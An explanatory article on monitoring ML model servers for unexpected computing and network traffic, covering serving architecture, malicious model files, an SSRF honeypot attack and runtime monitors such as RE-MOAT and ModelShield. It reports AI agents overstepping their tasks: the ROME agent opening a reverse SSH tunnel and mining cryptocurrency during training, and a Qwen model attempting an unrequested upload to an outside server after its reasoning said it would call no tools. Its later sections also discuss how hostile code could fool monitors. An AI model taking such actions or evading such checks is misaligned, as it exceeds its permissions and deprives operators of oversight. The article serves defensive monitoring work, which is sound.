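# Detecting unexpected computing and network traffic by a machine learning model at inference

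## What a model server does, with and without a request

A model server is a program that keeps a trained machine learning model in memory and runs it whenever a user or another program sends an input. Each run is called inference, as opposed to training, when the model's numbers are still changing. The server's activity follows its requests fairly closely. It computes heavily while it produces an answer and does little between answers, and most of what it sends over the network goes back to whoever sent the input. A runtime monitor, meaning a program that watches the server while it runs, can use this pattern to spot activity that someone should investigate. For example, the accelerators (the chips, usually graphics processors or GPUs, that do most of the arithmetic) might be busy when the log shows no request, or a server that only answers questions might open a connection to an address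 that nobody recognises.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers and found that much of the attention was on model performance and on drift, which occurs when live inputs diverge from the training data. Monitors for these purposes look at inputs and predictions. To see which files the server opens and which addresses it contacts, an operator needs a lower-level monitor, and much of the difficulty in building one is knowing what a healthy server does on its own.

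### Weights, artefact, process and tools

People use "the model" for four different things, and a complaint that "the model opened a connection" could refer to three of them.

A model's weights are large arrays of numbers that training produces. They cannot open a file or a connection, and nothing happens until a program reads them and multiplies them with an input. The word "model" in "network traffic by a machine learning model" therefore cannot refer to the weights.

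The model artefact is the file or set of files used to store and share a trained model. Its format affects whether loading the model can run code. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) class SafeTensors and GGUF as formats that hold only weights, and note that SafeTensors rules out code execution by design. Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, permits arbitrary code to run while a program loads the file. PyTorch, one of the main machine learning frameworks, has its own format, which wraps pickle data in a zip archive.

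A weights-only file reduces the risk at loading but doesn't remove it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that the description of the model's layers, any custom code and the preprocessing steps still have to come from somewhere, so the operator ends up trusting those instead. A "safe" label on a format isn't conclusive either. The paper gives the example of a vulnerability from early 2025 in the .keras format, which let an attacker run code by exploiting how the Keras framework looks up and builds a model's components, even with the framework's safe mode on.

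The serving process is the program that loads the artefact, receives requests and returns outputs. It is ordinary software and can open any file or connection that its user account allows. vLLM, an open-source server for language models, is a convenient example because it is widely used. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports more than 2.5 million image pulls (downloads of the ready-made package) a month, by the project's own count.

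A language model that can search the web or run code does so by producing text that names a tool and its arguments. Another program reads that text and carries out the action. Any resulting network connection therefore often belongs to a different process from the one that holds the weights, possibly on a different machine.

### One request from arrival to answer

Before the server can answer requests, it has to load the model by reading the artefact from storage and rebuilding the model in memory. Loading and inference are the two main phases of serving a model, and each has its own normal behaviour. For example, reading forty gigabytes from disk is routine during loading but very odd during inference.

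vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes three main kinds of process, and a request passes through all of them. The API server process takes in the request over HTTP and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments on which a language model operates. This costs some processor time, a little main memory and one inbound network connection. The accelerator has nothing to do yet. The API server then hands the tokens to an engine core process through a socket, a channel between programs. On a single machine that traffic need not leave the host, but a monitor that counts every socket as a network connection will count this one too.

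The engine core schedules requests by picking which ones will run in the next step and assigning them space in the KV cache. The cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens each time it generates a new one. Scheduling also runs on the CPU, while the KV cache is normally in the accelerator's memory.

The worker processes, one for each GPU, then run the model. Each worker holds its share of the weights and executes forward passes, in which data runs once through all the model's layers. The first pass covers the whole prompt and is compute-intensive. After that, each generated token needs another pass and the KV cache keeps growing, as Red Hat explains in a lesson on vLLM. An answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 passes, unless the server uses a technique that yields several tokens per pass. Meanwhile, the API server streams the generated text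 to the client, sending very little data compared with the amount of computation needed to produce it.

A request is open from the moment the server receives it until the answer is complete. The weights stay in memory afterward, and the server may also keep parts of the KV cache in case a later prompt begins with the same words. High memory use is therefore poor evidence of an open request, and high accelerator use is much better.

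Large deployments have more complicated network traffic. A vLLM server with four GPUs typically runs six processes, and the documentation's example with eight GPUs and four copies of part of the model runs seventeen. When a model spans several machines, the accelerators exchange intermediate results during each pass. Some operators also use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate tokens, which vLLM recommends for certain very large models. The KV cache then has to cross the network between the two stages of a request. These transfers are all legitimate egress, which is traffic that leaves a container or host.

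### How the activity becomes visible

To open a file or reach the network, a program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, for example, a program contacts a remote server by issuing the connect system call with the destination as an argument. A monitor can therefore watch for these actions in one place, the system calls, whatever framework or file format led to them.

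System-call tracing mostly misses arithmetic. Digregorio and colleagues ran their models on CPUs and found that the overhead of tracing inference depended little on model size, because matrix operations make no system calls. A process that uses a GPU does make some calls to the GPU's driver, but their number is unlikely to be a good guide to the amount of computing. A system-call monitor can therefore report a new connection within moments and still miss a GPU that has been computing all night, so the operator needs to measure computing separately.

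Many monitors record system calls on Linux with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. An operator could attach one to the connect call to record the time, process number and destination of every attempt. Ali and Case chose eBPF for their detector partly because the monitored process cannot detect it, whereas it can detect ptrace, an older debugging interface.

Many operators run the server in a container, which is a process or group of processes that the kernel isolates. The container has its own view of files and the network, and the kernel tracks its resource use separately. An example command in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* starts vLLM in a container with access to the machine's GPUs, opens port 8000 for requests and shares a single cache directory with the host. Containers are useful for monitoring because they clearly separate the server's processes from others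 on the machine.

### Legitimate work without a request

If a server without requests did nothing whatever, detection would be trivial. In practice it does a fair amount.

Loading a model makes heavy use of storage, memory and sometimes the network before any user sends a request. According to Ali and Case, a single load command can generate thousands of system calls from the framework, the GPU software and libraries as well as from the model file. The model may come from a remote store, and Red Hat's *Environment variables* lists settings for the address and keys of an S3 store, a common kind of cloud storage. During the warm-up that follows, vLLM's workers use the accelerator without any request to capture CUDA graphs, which are recordings of GPU operations that they can replay quickly later.

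Model servers also load weights repeatedly. vLLM (2025) put the time needed to swap models on demand at 30 to more than 100 seconds per switch, and offers a "sleep mode" as a faster alternative. The lighter of its two levels moves the weights to main memory and discards the KV cache, while the deeper one discards both. Either level can move or discard many gigabytes while no request is open. Failures and changes in demand cause more loading at unplanned times. *Data parallel attention*, from the documentation for Ray, a framework for running programs across many machines, describes a controller that restarts an entire group of model copies when one of them fails. Scaling up also causes loading, since each new copy has to load its weights.

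Health probes are short, regular checks that a server still works. Many only read a status page, but some run the model. SGLang, another open-source server, offers both kinds, and the log in SGLang's *Native APIs* shows the second kind triggering a real one-token batch. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for coordinating inference across machines, can send a test request after an endpoint has been inactive for ten seconds. NVIDIA's *Health Checks* describes a request that generates one token, typically in under 100 milliseconds. Such requests would keep an otherwise idle accelerator busy for about one per cent of the time or less, at regular ten-second intervals.

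Whether a given server does this has to be checked on that server. The same NVIDIA page lists the probes as on by default under Kubernetes, the widely used system for running containers, while NVIDIA's *Health Check Reference* lists them as off by default. The reference also states that a probe takes the worker's normal inference path and carries a mark identifying it as a health check. A monitor that reads only the log of user requests could easily miss that mark and record computation with no apparent cause.

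Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Several copies of part of such a model may have to synchronise on every forward pass. According to vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment*, whenever any copy has a request in progress, the copies without one run empty "dummy" passes. A GPU can therefore be busy on a machine that has received nothing, because of a request on another machine. The operator has to check whether a request was open anywhere in the deployment, not just on that host. These servers also rebalance from time to time by moving expert weights between accelerators without a restart.

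Processor load is an even noisier signal. vLLM's engine core runs a busy loop that constantly checks for new work, and a reply in the forum thread *vLLM Hihg CPU usage when doin nothing* describes this polling as a known cause of processor cores at 100% with no requests. The suggested remedy is a setting that lets the server sleep when idle. A user in *With two Sparks, vLLM 0.18.1rc0 still hammering two cores at 100%* reported the same symptom on a two-machine setup and believed that newer versions ignore the setting. These forum reports are anecdotal, but they are enough to make processor load alone a weak basis for an alarm.

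On the network, a quiet server still exports metrics to a collection system, answers the status probes and exchanges heartbeats, the short messages by which machines confirm to each other that they are running. This traffic usually stays inside the operator's own network, unlike usage statistics. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* states that the software collects anonymous data by default, such as the type of GPU and the model's architecture. A module in vLLM's source code sends a first report and then another every ten minutes while the process runs, 144 a day, whether or not any request arrives. The code also appends each report to a file in the user's home directory before trying to send it. If a firewall blocks the connection, the code records the failure only as a debugging message, so an operator who does not know about that file may first notice the attempts in a network monitor. Text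 Generation Inference, Hugging Face's server, sends a usage heartbeat every 15 minutes, but only inside a Docker container, according to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*. Both projects document a way to switch the reports off, and Red Hat's example command does so for vLLM.

### Where unexpected activity comes from

Once an operator has accounted for all of that, four kinds of cause remain for activity that still looks wrong.

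Someone may publish a model file that carries or triggers hostile code, which runs with the serving process's permissions. The code can act during inference as well as when the model loads. Digregorio and colleagues tested TensorFlow models that misuse the framework's legitimate operations during inference. One model read a private key from disk and sent it to a remote server.

An attacker can also compromise the server when the model file is clean, so scanning the file will not detect the intrusion. The attacker may get in through a flaw in the serving software, a vulnerable library or a stolen password, and then use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or copy the weights, for example.

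A tool-using agent is a language model that pursues a task through repeated tool calls. It may cause unexpected activity without any intruder or broken software, because the model's output can call for an action outside its task and the surrounding program then performs it. Such an action is hard for a monitor to detect because it often takes place while a request is open and through a tool that the operator supplied.

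Ordinary faults and telemetry that the operator did not know about can also cause unexpected activity. In the thread *vLLM 0.20.1, Radeon AI 9700, 1 CPU core at 100%*, a user traced the load on an idle server, which was not under attack, to a system call that appeared to return immediately and repeatedly instead of waiting for a GPU event. Such causes are probably much more common than attacks, so operators will soon ignore a monitor that treats every surprise as an intrusion.

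### Two questions about every event

For each connection, file access or burst of computing, the operator needs to know whether a request was open at the time and whether the action was expected in that phase. Digregorio and colleagues define an expected action as one consistent with the software's intended behaviour in a given context, based on its specification, its typical use or an administrator's policy. They give the example of a model that connects to a remote server while loading from a local file, which they consider suspicious. Ali and Case also treat the phases separately, because the same sequence of system calls can be harmless during loading and malicious during inference.

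The lists of expected actions can be short. Digregorio and colleagues needed between 4 and 21 entries for each combination of framework and phase, covering loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, and inference alone in TensorFlow. But they isolated each framework call and completed the initialisation beforehand, so a live server with health probes, metrics and usage reports will need a longer list.

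The answers are most useful in combination. An unlisted connection with no request open is hard to explain as normal operation, while a heartbeat with no request open is fine because the operator has listed it. A file read that would be normal during loading deserves attention if it happens halfway through a response, even though a request is open. But some harmful activity passes both checks. If a compromised server copies a secret into the text of an ordinary response, a request is open, the destination is the client who sent it, and the response leaves by the usual system calls.

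## Cases of unexpected computing and network traffic

Most documented cases come from researchers who ran a suspicious file in a virtual machine, built an attack to show that it works, or left a vulnerable server online as bait. Few come from servers in ordinary use. The cases are still useful for designing a monitor because they show what traces the activity left and whether a request was open at the time. They probably over-represent activity that is easy to detect, since a payload that contacts no other machine gives researchers much less to find.

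### Code that runs while a model loads

Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, the most widely used platform for sharing models, between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their scanner loads each model, gives it an artificial input and records the system calls. They confirmed that 41 of the models were malicious and describe two in detail.

The first, uploaded on 27 March, was disguised as a copy of the language model Qwen2. The weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes. It held a single pickle instruction that started a reverse shell, a command line on the victim's machine that connects out to the attacker and runs the commands the attacker sends back. Attackers prefer this direction because many firewalls block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. After three days, the file had been downloaded 108 times and none of the platform's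 scanners had flagged it.

The trace shows Python opening the model file, unpacking it into a temporary folder and starting another process. Two more processes followed, and the last of the four, a shell, tried to connect to an outside address. A monitor that followed only the original Python process would have missed this attempt. The trace ends with two short error messages, so the attempt seems not to have produced a working remote session.

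The second sample imitated a set of LoRA weights, a small add-on that adapts a larger model to a task. As it loaded, the file started a shell, looked up the machine's name, user and kernel version, read the list of user accounts and collected the environment variables, where operators often keep passwords and access keys. It then sent this data to four outside addresses over HTTPS. These destinations were suspicious, but an operator could have learned very little from the port number, because ordinary secure web traffic uses the same port.

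The list of user accounts also appears in the first sample's trace, but there a standard system library read it while unpacking the archive, with no malicious purpose. A monitor that raised an alarm at every read of that file would have correctly flagged both samples, but the first only by luck, because it would have been responding to a harmless read. Ali and Case's scanner avoids this problem by flagging a sensitive read only if a harmful step, such as a transmission, follows.

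The scanner, not an operator, caught both cases. Hugging Face removed the first model within two days of the researchers' report, and Amazon's cloud division, which hosted the server that the shell connected to, acted against that address. It's unclear whether anybody was harmed. The researchers ran the files in isolated virtual machines, and a download count doesn't show how many people loaded a file. A later sample from the same project had 126 downloads when the scanner caught it, within an hour of upload. Many of these downloads were probably automated, since an unknown model is unlikely to find that many human users in an hour.

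Both samples acted before the server could have accepted a request, but many others act later. Of the 41 malicious models, Ali and Case caught 22 during loading and 19 only after their scanner had started to use the loaded model. An operator who monitors models closely only while they load would miss nearly half of such a collection.

### Attacks that run during inference

TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, can save a model as a graph of operations that a server executes for each input. Most of these operations do arithmetic, but some can read files or send messages. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, examined TensorFlow 2.15.0 and found 1,083 functions that persist in a saved model. They used 20 of them to build a set of attacks called TensorAbuse. The attacks need no foreign code because they use only operations that TensorFlow supports.

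Nabeel and Starov (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, explain why an attacker would avoid TensorFlow's standard operations for reading files, writing files, sending data and receiving data. Malware needs to do all four, but a model that uses the standard operations openly looks suspicious to anyone who inspects it. The attacker therefore looks for operations with a different official purpose that can do the same job. Ali and Case give two examples, one meant for reading data records and the other for debugging.

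The four TensorAbuse attacks all start during inference, while a request is open, but they leave different traces. Digregorio and colleagues ran the published versions:

- The file leak is the private-key theft from the previous section. A monitor can see a file access followed by a connection.
- The IP exposure attack only contacts a malicious server, which thereby learns the victim's address. It need not touch a sensitive file, so the connection may be the only clue.
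- The code execution attack writes a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library. The file does nothing until a program imports that library, which could be long after the request has ended.
- The shell access attack adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in to the machine, and sends the user name to a remote server. The attacker can then log in over SSH, the usual protocol for remote administration.

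The last two are difficult for a monitor that examines one request at a time. A small file write during a request may cause damage hours later through a different process. If the monitor has discarded its record of the write by then, the operator will have trouble connecting the damage to it.

The researchers built these attacks as demonstrations rather than finding them in the wild. When Zhu and colleagues tested existing defences, Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the scanner ModelScan detected none of the four attacks. The system calls were still visible, and Digregorio and colleagues' runtime monitor flagged every attack during inference.

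In 2023 the security blog 5stars217 described how to hide a malicious model in KServe, a tool that deploys models on Kubernetes. The attacker puts a malicious TensorFlow model in a container image and uploads the image to a registry, from which KServe fetches and runs it. According to the post, the model still does its usual inference, with no effect on its accuracy. Monitoring for drift or falling performance would therefore not detect it.

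The KServe demonstration also shows why restarting a suspicious server may not help. The image and the model stay in the organisation's own registries, so a restart loads the payload again. The post gives the steps for building and deploying the container but no measured run, trace or alert, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond what is possible.

### A clean model on a vulnerable server

LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving language models, including models that accept images, had a flaw that could cause unexpected network traffic without a malicious model. A user can send an image as a web address, which the server fetches. Versions before the fix did not check where that address pointed, so an outsider could make the server send requests to machines that only the server could reach. This is called server-side request forgery.

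Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server that the security company put online to attract attackers. The first attempt came on 22 April 2026, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. A less visible advisory had been on the project's own page since 18 April, so the attacker may have had about three and a half days to prepare. Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time and concluded that the advisory held enough detail for someone to write an exploit from scratch.

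The session lasted eight minutes and consisted of ten distinct requests. The attacker first entered the address of the cloud provider's metadata service where an image address was expected. A machine can use this internal service to get temporary credentials for its cloud account. According to Sysdig, the credentials on GPU machines often give access to stored models and training data. The attacker then tried the usual port for Redis, a database that inference servers often use for caching.

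About three minutes later, the attacker tested whether the server could reach the internet, using a public service that records who contacts it. The attacker also read the server's interface description and tried an administrative function that can disconnect the machines that process prompts from those that generate tokens. That function required no password by default. Finally, the attacker tried three local ports in 36 seconds, a pace that Sysdig attributes to a script.

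Every forged fetch occurred while a request was open, and fetching images is a normal part of the server's job in this phase. Only the destination was wrong. An operator who logged just times and token counts might have seen eight minutes of light use by one client.

Sysdig recommends watching for connections from inference processes to local and private addresses, and expects none in normal operation. This is too strict for many of the servers in the previous section, whose processes may communicate over local sockets or exchange data with other machines on a private network. A connection to the metadata service is a much better warning sign, since few inference processes should need it while answering a question. Sysdig sells a product with rules for detecting these connections, so it has a commercial interest in its advice, but the timeline and the list of addresses don't depend on the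 product.

### Agents that act outside their task

The best-known case of an agent causing unexpected traffic involves ROME, an open-source model that a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba described in *Let It Flow* (2025).

The incident happened during training, so it may not fully apply to a deployed server. The team was using reinforcement learning. The model used tools to attempt tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and training then adjusted its weights based on the results. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal network resources, and others resembled cryptocurrency-mining traffic.

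The team first suspected a misconfigured firewall or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in time. The engineers then compared the alert times with their system measurements and the records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. In the model's logs, the engineers saw it start the calls that led to the connections.

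In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. Like a reverse shell, such a tunnel starts from inside the network, so rules that block incoming connections don't stop it. The team also found that the agent had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for training. The task prompts didn't ask for the tunnel or the mining, and the tasks didn't require either.

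A match in time between alerts and tool calls would be weak evidence on its own. The team's sandbox system can run tens of thousands of environments at once, and with that many episodes in progress, any alert will coincide with some of them by chance. The logs of the tool calls are considerably better evidence because they connect the agent directly to the network actions. The team doesn't report the number of alerts and affected episodes or estimate the computing lost to mining, either of which would strengthen its account of the incident.

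The team didn't discover the mining through computing measurements, because GPUs in a training cluster are supposed to be busy. Mining hardly stands out there, although connections to a mining service do. The same mining would be much easier to spot on a server with long idle periods. The team responded by building training examples of safe behaviour and a system for testing the agent with security traps. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) adds that the researchers tightened the restrictions on the model. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning, not the escape plan that the headline suggests.

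A second case involves deployed weights rather than training. On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published an account of testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model that anyone can download. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, the model examined the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

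InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* quotes Cohere's post and adds the sequence of events. The agent listed a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, read the network's name-lookup settings and then attempted the upload. The model had written in its reasoning that it would not call any tools, so a monitor that used that text to predict network activity would have been wrong.

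The behaviour was also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to Cohere, and rerunning the same prompt produced an ordinary answer. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 actions would have at most about a 10% chance of showing it. In a service handling ten million actions a week, there could be up to 100 attempts weekly, so testing before deployment is a poor substitute for monitoring the live system.

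Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. To investigate, its researchers gave the model the beginning of a download command and let it write the rest. When they included the option to save the result to a file, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and matches with a watchlist of suspicious addresses rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent. *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, in The Indian Express, reports the objection that this method steers the model towards the behaviour and doesn't measure how often it occurs naturally. The objection is fair for the percentages but doesn't apply to the original upload attempt, which happened without such steering.

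Outside researchers cited by the newspaper favour an innocent explanation. The model could have learned to produce such addresses if Alibaba trained it in practice environments that routinely stored files on Alibaba's servers. This seems more likely than a hidden instruction to send data to Alibaba, because the behaviour was rare and the file contained only placeholder text. Cohere sells competing models, so its framing warrants some caution, but it has published the raw traces for others to check.

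InsiderLLM also relays reports from people running related models at home. One user counted 16 fetches of invented Alibaba addresses in a single session, and another recorded 367 attempts. These individual accounts are weaker evidence than Cohere's traces, but they suggest that such requests can leave a machine when no sandbox stops them. As with other tool calls, a monitor attached only to the process holding the weights could miss these requests.

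### The cases compared

Only the two Hugging Face samples clearly acted with no request or task in progress. A monitor that looked for activity only in idle periods would have missed most of the other cases, at least when they began.

| Case | Phase | Request or task active? | Signal that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse shell in a false Qwen2 model | Loading | No | New shell processes and an outside connection, in a scanner's trace |
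| Reconnaissance in false LoRA weights | Loading | No | System and account lookups followed by outside connections, in a scanner's trace |
| TensorAbuse demonstrations | Inference | Yes | File access or connections, in a research monitor's trace |
| KServe demonstration | Not specified | Not specified | None reported |
| LMDeploy request forgery | Inference, while fetching an image | Yes, for the forged fetches | Requests for internal addresses, recorded by a honeypot |
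| ROME | Training with tools | Yes | Firewall alerts, which the team matched to tool calls |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Inference with tools | Yes | A blocked upload and the record of the agent's actions |

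## Linking observed activity to a request

In most of the cases above, researchers used traces and logs to work out afterwards whether a request had been open at the time of the event. A live monitor has to determine this while the server is running. It also has to attribute each event to the request, phase or process that caused it.

### Records of open requests

An operator can learn about open requests from the gateway in front of the server, from the server's own count, or from hooks around the framework's inference call.

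A gateway is a program that receives requests from outside and forwards them to a server. Contour is a gateway for Kubernetes, and its documentation page *Access logging* lists the fields that its log can hold, including a request identifier, the duration and the address of the server that handled the request. According to Envoy's *Access logging*, the Envoy proxy writes an entry only at the end of a request unless the operator changes the default. If an answer takes two minutes, a monitor relying on this log would have no request to match to the computing during that time. The operator can turn on an additional entry when a request arrives, but at that point Envoy hasn't yet selected the server that will handle it.

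If the gateway runs on a separate machine, a compromised server can't rewrite the gateway's log. The server can still delay the end of a response, which keeps the request open and makes other work look like part of it. An attacker could also send requests as a client for the same purpose. The log also omits requests that bypass the gateway, such as a health probe that another program sends straight to the server.

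The server's own count of requests is closer to the computation. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists separate counts for requests in the batches that the model is executing and requests that are waiting. Both kinds are open, so a monitor should add the two counts. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a paper on modelling the power use of inference, counts a request as active only from the start of prompt processing to the final token. This definition works well for predicting power, since a waiting request needs little computing, but less well for explaining connections, because a server may fetch an image for a request before the model has started on it.

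The count can also miss short requests that start and finish between readings. In an example from vLLM's *Metrics*, a collection program polls the server every second, while the server's text log gets a summary every five seconds. One-second polling would catch a 100-millisecond health probe only about one time in ten. Running totals, such as the number of finished requests or generated tokens, are better because the difference between two readings includes everything that finished in between.

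All of these figures come from the software under suspicion. An attacker who controls the serving process could hide a mining job by reporting a fake request, or leave out an unauthorised user's requests.

A hook is code that runs when a program enters or leaves a chosen function. A hook around the inference call can record exactly when the model runs and on which thread. A thread is a sequence of instructions that the operating system schedules separately, and one process can have many. But hostile code in the same process may be able to remove the hook. It could also call the inference function with a dummy input so that its own activity appears to belong to a genuine run.

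Operators can also attach hooks from outside the program. *ProfInfer* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used eBPF to attach probes to functions of llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine, without modifying or recompiling it. The aim was to diagnose slow inference rather than detect attacks. This technique would probably make a hook harder to remove, but it wouldn't prevent dummy calls.

For security, it seems best to treat the gateway log as the main evidence that a request exists and to check the server's records against it. If the server reports a request that the gateway never forwarded, the discrepancy needs an explanation. A shared identifier makes this comparison much easier. llm-d, a project for coordinating many inference servers, passes one trace identifier from the gateway through the scheduler and the cache to vLLM. A compromised server could attach a genuine identifier to the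 wrong activity, but it couldn't add an entry to the gateway log.

The records also need comparable timestamps. vLLM measures intervals with monotonic clocks, which aren't affected by corrections to the system time. According to its documentation, readings from these clocks can't be compared across processes. A monitor that combines gateway entries with system calls therefore needs synchronised clocks and some tolerance for timing error.

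### Which actions a phase allows

An action that occurs while a request is open may still be abnormal. Digregorio and colleagues address this problem with a design called MOAT, which they implemented for Linux as RE-MOAT.

In MOAT, an action is any operation by the software that involves the host system, such as reading a file or opening a connection. Actions are distinguished by their details, so reading the model file and reading the list of user accounts are different actions, as are opening the model file for reading and opening it for writing.

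Let *A* be the set of all possible actions. MOAT specifies a set *E* of expected actions for each pair of framework and phase. The set *U* of unexpected actions contains all other actions in *A*. Malicious actions, which are intended to harm the system, form a subset *M* of *U*. The monitor can't observe intent, so it flags every action in *U*.

This works well if *U* contains little besides *M*. Digregorio and colleagues argue that this is realistic because many models run through the same few framework functions, whereas two text editors can legitimately behave differently. The definition also makes the stronger assumption that every malicious action falls outside *E*. This assumption fails when an attacker hides a secret in an ordinary response, because doing so uses only expected actions.

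The team built the sets by running 600 benign models it had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. An analyst then checked by hand whether an untrusted model could abuse each new kind of action, which took between ten minutes and three hours. If so, the entry had to be narrower, for example covering a single file instead of a whole folder. The five combinations of framework and phase needed 27 distinct entries in total.

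The published summary for loading a PyTorch model permits reading from the Python installation and the model's folder, writing to PyTorch's temporary loading paths, and a few harmless operations such as getting the time. This summary and those for Keras loading, Keras inference and TensorFlow inference contain no network actions.

### How RE-MOAT marks a phase

RE-MOAT runs one framework call at a time and traces only that call:

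1. A controlling program, the orchestrator, completes the initialisation. It imports the framework, checks for a GPU and does any other set-up.
2. The orchestrator selects the set of expected actions for the framework and phase.
3. Immediately before the framework call, the process sends itself a signal, a short notification that the operating system delivers. The tracer intercepts the signal and starts recording system calls.
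4. The framework loads or runs the model. At each system call, the tracer works out the action from the call and its arguments, then looks for it in the expected set. The arguments matter because one system call can have several uses. For example, clone can start either a thread or a new process.
5. If the action is not in the set, RE-MOAT logs it with its arguments. Another implementation could stop the model instead.
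6. When the framework call returns, the process sends itself a different signal and the tracer stops.

The initialisation step prevents false alarms caused by library set-up. Many libraries postpone part of their set-up until a program first uses them, which can be while a model is loading. Digregorio and colleagues found that another tracing tool, ModelTracer, had flagged a harmless model because a socket call occurred during loading. The call came from a library that the Hugging Face software had imported. RE-MOAT had imported that library before it started tracing, so it didn't attribute the call to the model.

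RE-MOAT stops recording at the closing signal, which is acceptable for scanning a file but not for monitoring a process that runs for weeks. On a live server, the tracer would have to run continuously, and the signals would only change which set of expected actions applies. Digregorio and colleagues also recommend a faster tracing mechanism than ptrace for live use.

The signals are a possible weakness. The process sends them to itself, so hostile code inside it could try to send the closing signal early, although this would take a system call that the tracer might flag. Digregorio and colleagues don't claim that RE-MOAT can resist an attacker actively trying to evade it.

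### The same connection in two phases

Suppose a server starts on Monday and downloads its model from a hub, a site for sharing models. On Tuesday it restarts and loads the saved copy from disk. Later that day, while answering a user, it opens a connection to the hub. This connection uses the same system call, address and port as Monday's.

On Monday, the server connects to the hub to load a model. The operator has included this connection in the expected set for loading, so the monitor only records it. On Tuesday, the server makes the same connection during inference, when all the weights are already in memory. The connection is not in the expected set for inference, so the monitor flags it.

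A monitor that only checked for an open request would wrongly flag Monday's download, because no request was open, and miss Tuesday's connection, because one was.

Tuesday's connection could still be harmless, perhaps a library checking for a newer version of the model. The phase in which it occurred gives the operator a reason to look for an explanation, but does not establish that an attack has occurred.

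RE-MOAT's published sets would flag Monday's connection too, since they contain no network actions. An operator could add the hub to the loading set, but it would be safer to download the file in a separate step and remove network access before the framework opens it. Otherwise, code in a malicious file could use the same permission while the file loads.

### How ModelShield follows a call

RE-MOAT attributes everything between two signals to one framework call. Ali and Case's scanner, ModelShield, instead attaches a label to each system call, so it can follow work that moves between threads and processes.

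When a program imports a framework, ModelShield replaces the framework's loading and inference functions with wrappers that do the same work. After a model loads, ModelShield also wraps the model's own methods, such as the one that generates text. Each time the program calls a wrapped function, the wrapper writes an identifier and the current phase into a table that the kernel can read. It stores the entry under the calling thread's number.

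The original function then runs on that thread. Whenever it makes a system call, an eBPF program in the kernel uses the thread's number to find the entry and adds the identifier and phase to the record of that call. A file read during loading is therefore labeled with the load that caused it, even among thousands of other system calls.

Frameworks often divide their work among several threads or processes. When a thread creates another thread or process, ModelShield copies its label to the new one. Thread pools are harder to label because their threads already exist and run a series of unrelated tasks. ModelShield therefore intercepts tasks submitted to Python thread pools and sets the correct label before each task begins. This may miss pools that a framework manages in compiled code, and a thread in such a pool could keep an old label.

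Sometimes a new process makes a system call before its label has arrived. ModelShield then tries other sources in a fixed order:

- its table of thread-pool tasks
- its record of which process or thread created which
- a table of labels that the application keeps for each thread
- the label of the model that it is currently analysing

The last of these defaults is safe in a scanner that analyses one model at a time. On a server with thirty open requests, a similar default would assign the activity to a request more or less arbitrarily, so a live monitor should probably record the activity as unattributed.

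ModelShield also checks whether separate events belong together. A program that reads a system file to look up an address and then opens an unrelated connection to download weights could appear to be stealing the file. ModelShield can require the amounts of data read and sent to roughly match before it treats the two events as one theft. It allows for encoding, so a 3,000-byte file could be sent as about 4,000 bytes of Base64, a common way of representing data as text.

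The phase labels are not always right. In the trace of the false Qwen2 model, the load call is labeled as loading, but the shell processes it started are labeled as inference. Ali and Case therefore count this model among the 19 they detected in the inference phase, even though its payload ran while the file was loading. So at most 18 of those models ran their payloads only when the models were used.

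### Whether to trust hooks inside the framework

Digregorio and colleagues considered putting the whole monitor inside the framework but rejected the idea. They argue that attackers can use the legitimate functions of even a non-malicious framework in unintended ways, and could do the same with a monitor built from those functions. They cite a vulnerability in Keras that let a model file turn off the framework's safe mode while loading. A file that can disable this protection might also disable a monitor.

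ModelShield's design is a partial answer, although Ali and Case don't present it as a reply to MOAT. The kernel records the system calls, and the wrappers inside the framework only supply the label. If a model reaches the network through an unwrapped function, the connection still appears in the trace and may get a label from one of the other sources.

Hostile code could still corrupt the labels, for example by replacing a wrapper or by waiting for a genuine inference call and acting under that call's label. Ali and Case exclude part of this problem by assuming that the attacker does not already have high-level access that would allow tampering with the kernel, the framework or ModelShield. That assumption is reasonable for scanning a newly downloaded file on an isolated machine, but much less so for a server that someone may already have compromised.

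RE-MOAT also depends on code in the monitored process to send the signals. Kernel tracing can establish that a connection happened, but establishing why requires information from the application. On a live server, the kernel's record of an action therefore deserves more trust than the label attached to it.

### Where attribution becomes uncertain

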